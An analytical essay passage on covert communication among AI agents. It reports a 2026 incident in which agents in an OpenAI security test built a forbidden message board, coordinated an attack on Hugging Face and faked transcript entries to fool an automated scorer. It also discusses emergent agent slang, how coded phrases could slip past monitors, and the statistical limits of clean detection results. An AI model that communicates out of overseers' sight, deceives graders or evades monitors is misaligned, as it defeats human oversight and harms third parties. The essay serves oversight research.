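The best-documented case of AI agents communicating without permission involved very little disguise. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.)

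The agents built the board in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. They wrote their messages as folder names, which any agent using the service could list. This was a covert channel because the service wasn't meant to carry messages, but the messages weren't disguised as innocent text. The first one read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Its sender was asking for ideas because it had to exploit a bug whose output no other part of the program used. The "zz" put messages at the top of the list, where other agents would see them first, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to avoid notice.

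The text was readable but often hard to follow. METR's investigators needed a lot of context to interpret it, and they say they don't know what one agent meant by binding "the forge". The agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too short to make sense. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Schroeder de Witt's argument depends on the same kind of shared background, but here it made messages shorter instead of hiding them.

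Some of the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read the record of their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain faked entries, all of them small tests. But the agents openly discussed these plans in their chains of thought, and METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

The habit of leaving messages began in training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first board to May 12, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI also found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes into shared storage to aid their memory or test a system. Other agents found the notes, concluded that they weren't alone and began to collaborate, and training reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level,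 but there was a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share.

A wording code could arise in much the same way, from an accident that training rewards. But these agents had little reason to develop one, because readable messages worked. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity around May 26. On June 27, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious traffic to a test that was using a message board, and decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI erased the board on July 6 while fixing a security problem, before the leaders responsible for incidents understood why the board mattered. Agents built new boards two days later.

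OpenAI has since greatly expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents that write down such plans are now more likely to be stopped, so plain text may no longer serve them as well. The July incident is weak evidence of how agents would write when a monitor acts on what they write, because hardly anyone did so at the time.

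### Slang among simulated citizens

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence AI reported that groups of agents had developed their own slang. Baronchelli (2026) summarises the experiment in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Baronchelli also worked on the study in which groups of models settled on one letter.

Emergence followed eight small populations of agents for days or weeks in simulated worlds. It didn't ask them to invent expressions or reward them for doing so. Agents in one world began calling independent reviewers "cold hands", and those in another said "the ledger remembers" to warn that bad behaviour would be held against those responsible. Typically one agent coined a phrase and the others adopted it, eventually without explaining it. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), agents used "the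 ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times.

Outsiders can learn the slang that AI agents develop, though the press has presented it as hidden, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent's remark about a paper that "ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" are reviewers, so the remark evidently means that three reviewers went through the paper and each round improved it.

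When a monitor sees shorthand it doesn't understand, it can ask for an explanation or work out the meaning from how agents use the words. A hidden message is harder to notice because it also has an ordinary meaning, which gives the monitor no reason to ask. For example, "The crates are almost ready" would hide a message much better than a remark about cold hands.

The steganographic gap alone doesn't distinguish hidden signals from slang, because slang also gives insiders an advantage over an outside reader. If the expressions are only slang, giving the outside reader a glossary should close the gap.

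Slang can still make monitoring harder. A monitor that is used to strange phrases may stop treating them as a warning, and a coded phrase could then pass as jargon. Downes also mentions that agents developed less slang when different models took part. Copies of one model probably tend to adopt the same new expressions, so mixing models might slow the spread of a private vocabulary. However, a few small populations are too little evidence to rely on.

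### How much a clean record proves

Nobody has found a code, which is more reassuring if people have tested many systems with good tests. Suppose a test catches a fixed share of the systems that use hidden codes and finds none in a random sample. The table shows how common codes could be among all systems while still leaving a 5% chance of that result.

| Systems tested, none found | Test catches half of the codes | Test catches one in ten |
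|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | no limit |
| 100 | 5.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 3% |

If a fairly good test found no codes in ten systems, half of all systems could still be using them. Clean results from a test that never catches a code would not be evidence that codes are absent, however many systems were tested.

Anthropic's check covers a few models from one company. It looks only for encoded reasoning that a model learned in reinforcement learning, and its detection rate is unknown. Methods for finding codes between agents have been tested on simulated markets, committees and card games, but not on the everyday messages between agents that companies use.

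Reading the messages is a poor substitute. METR had too much text to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. The scans it describes looked for things like deception, tampering and attempts to avoid detection, which a subtle preference for one wording over another would not show. In the laboratory, a Sol monitor had approved every coded update that another instance of Sol wrote. Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled its investigators.

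The lack of known cases is stronger evidence about crude signals than about subtle ones. If agents regularly exchanged text that made no sense for the task, people would probably have noticed, as they noticed o3's vocabulary and the slang. The July agents developed mailboxes, rules for vetoing each other's plans and a system of digital signatures within days, so they were clearly able to agree on conventions. The conventions that METR describes were for working together, not for hiding what they said. This counts against the idea that capable agents will disguise their messages whenever they cooperate.

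The July message board would be a good place to look for subtler codes, since METR identified about 63,000 messages and could trace nearly all of them to the agents that wrote them. A researcher could reword a message, replay it to the receiver's model and see whether the model acted differently, as in Denamganaï's test. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR was never able to query and that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted.
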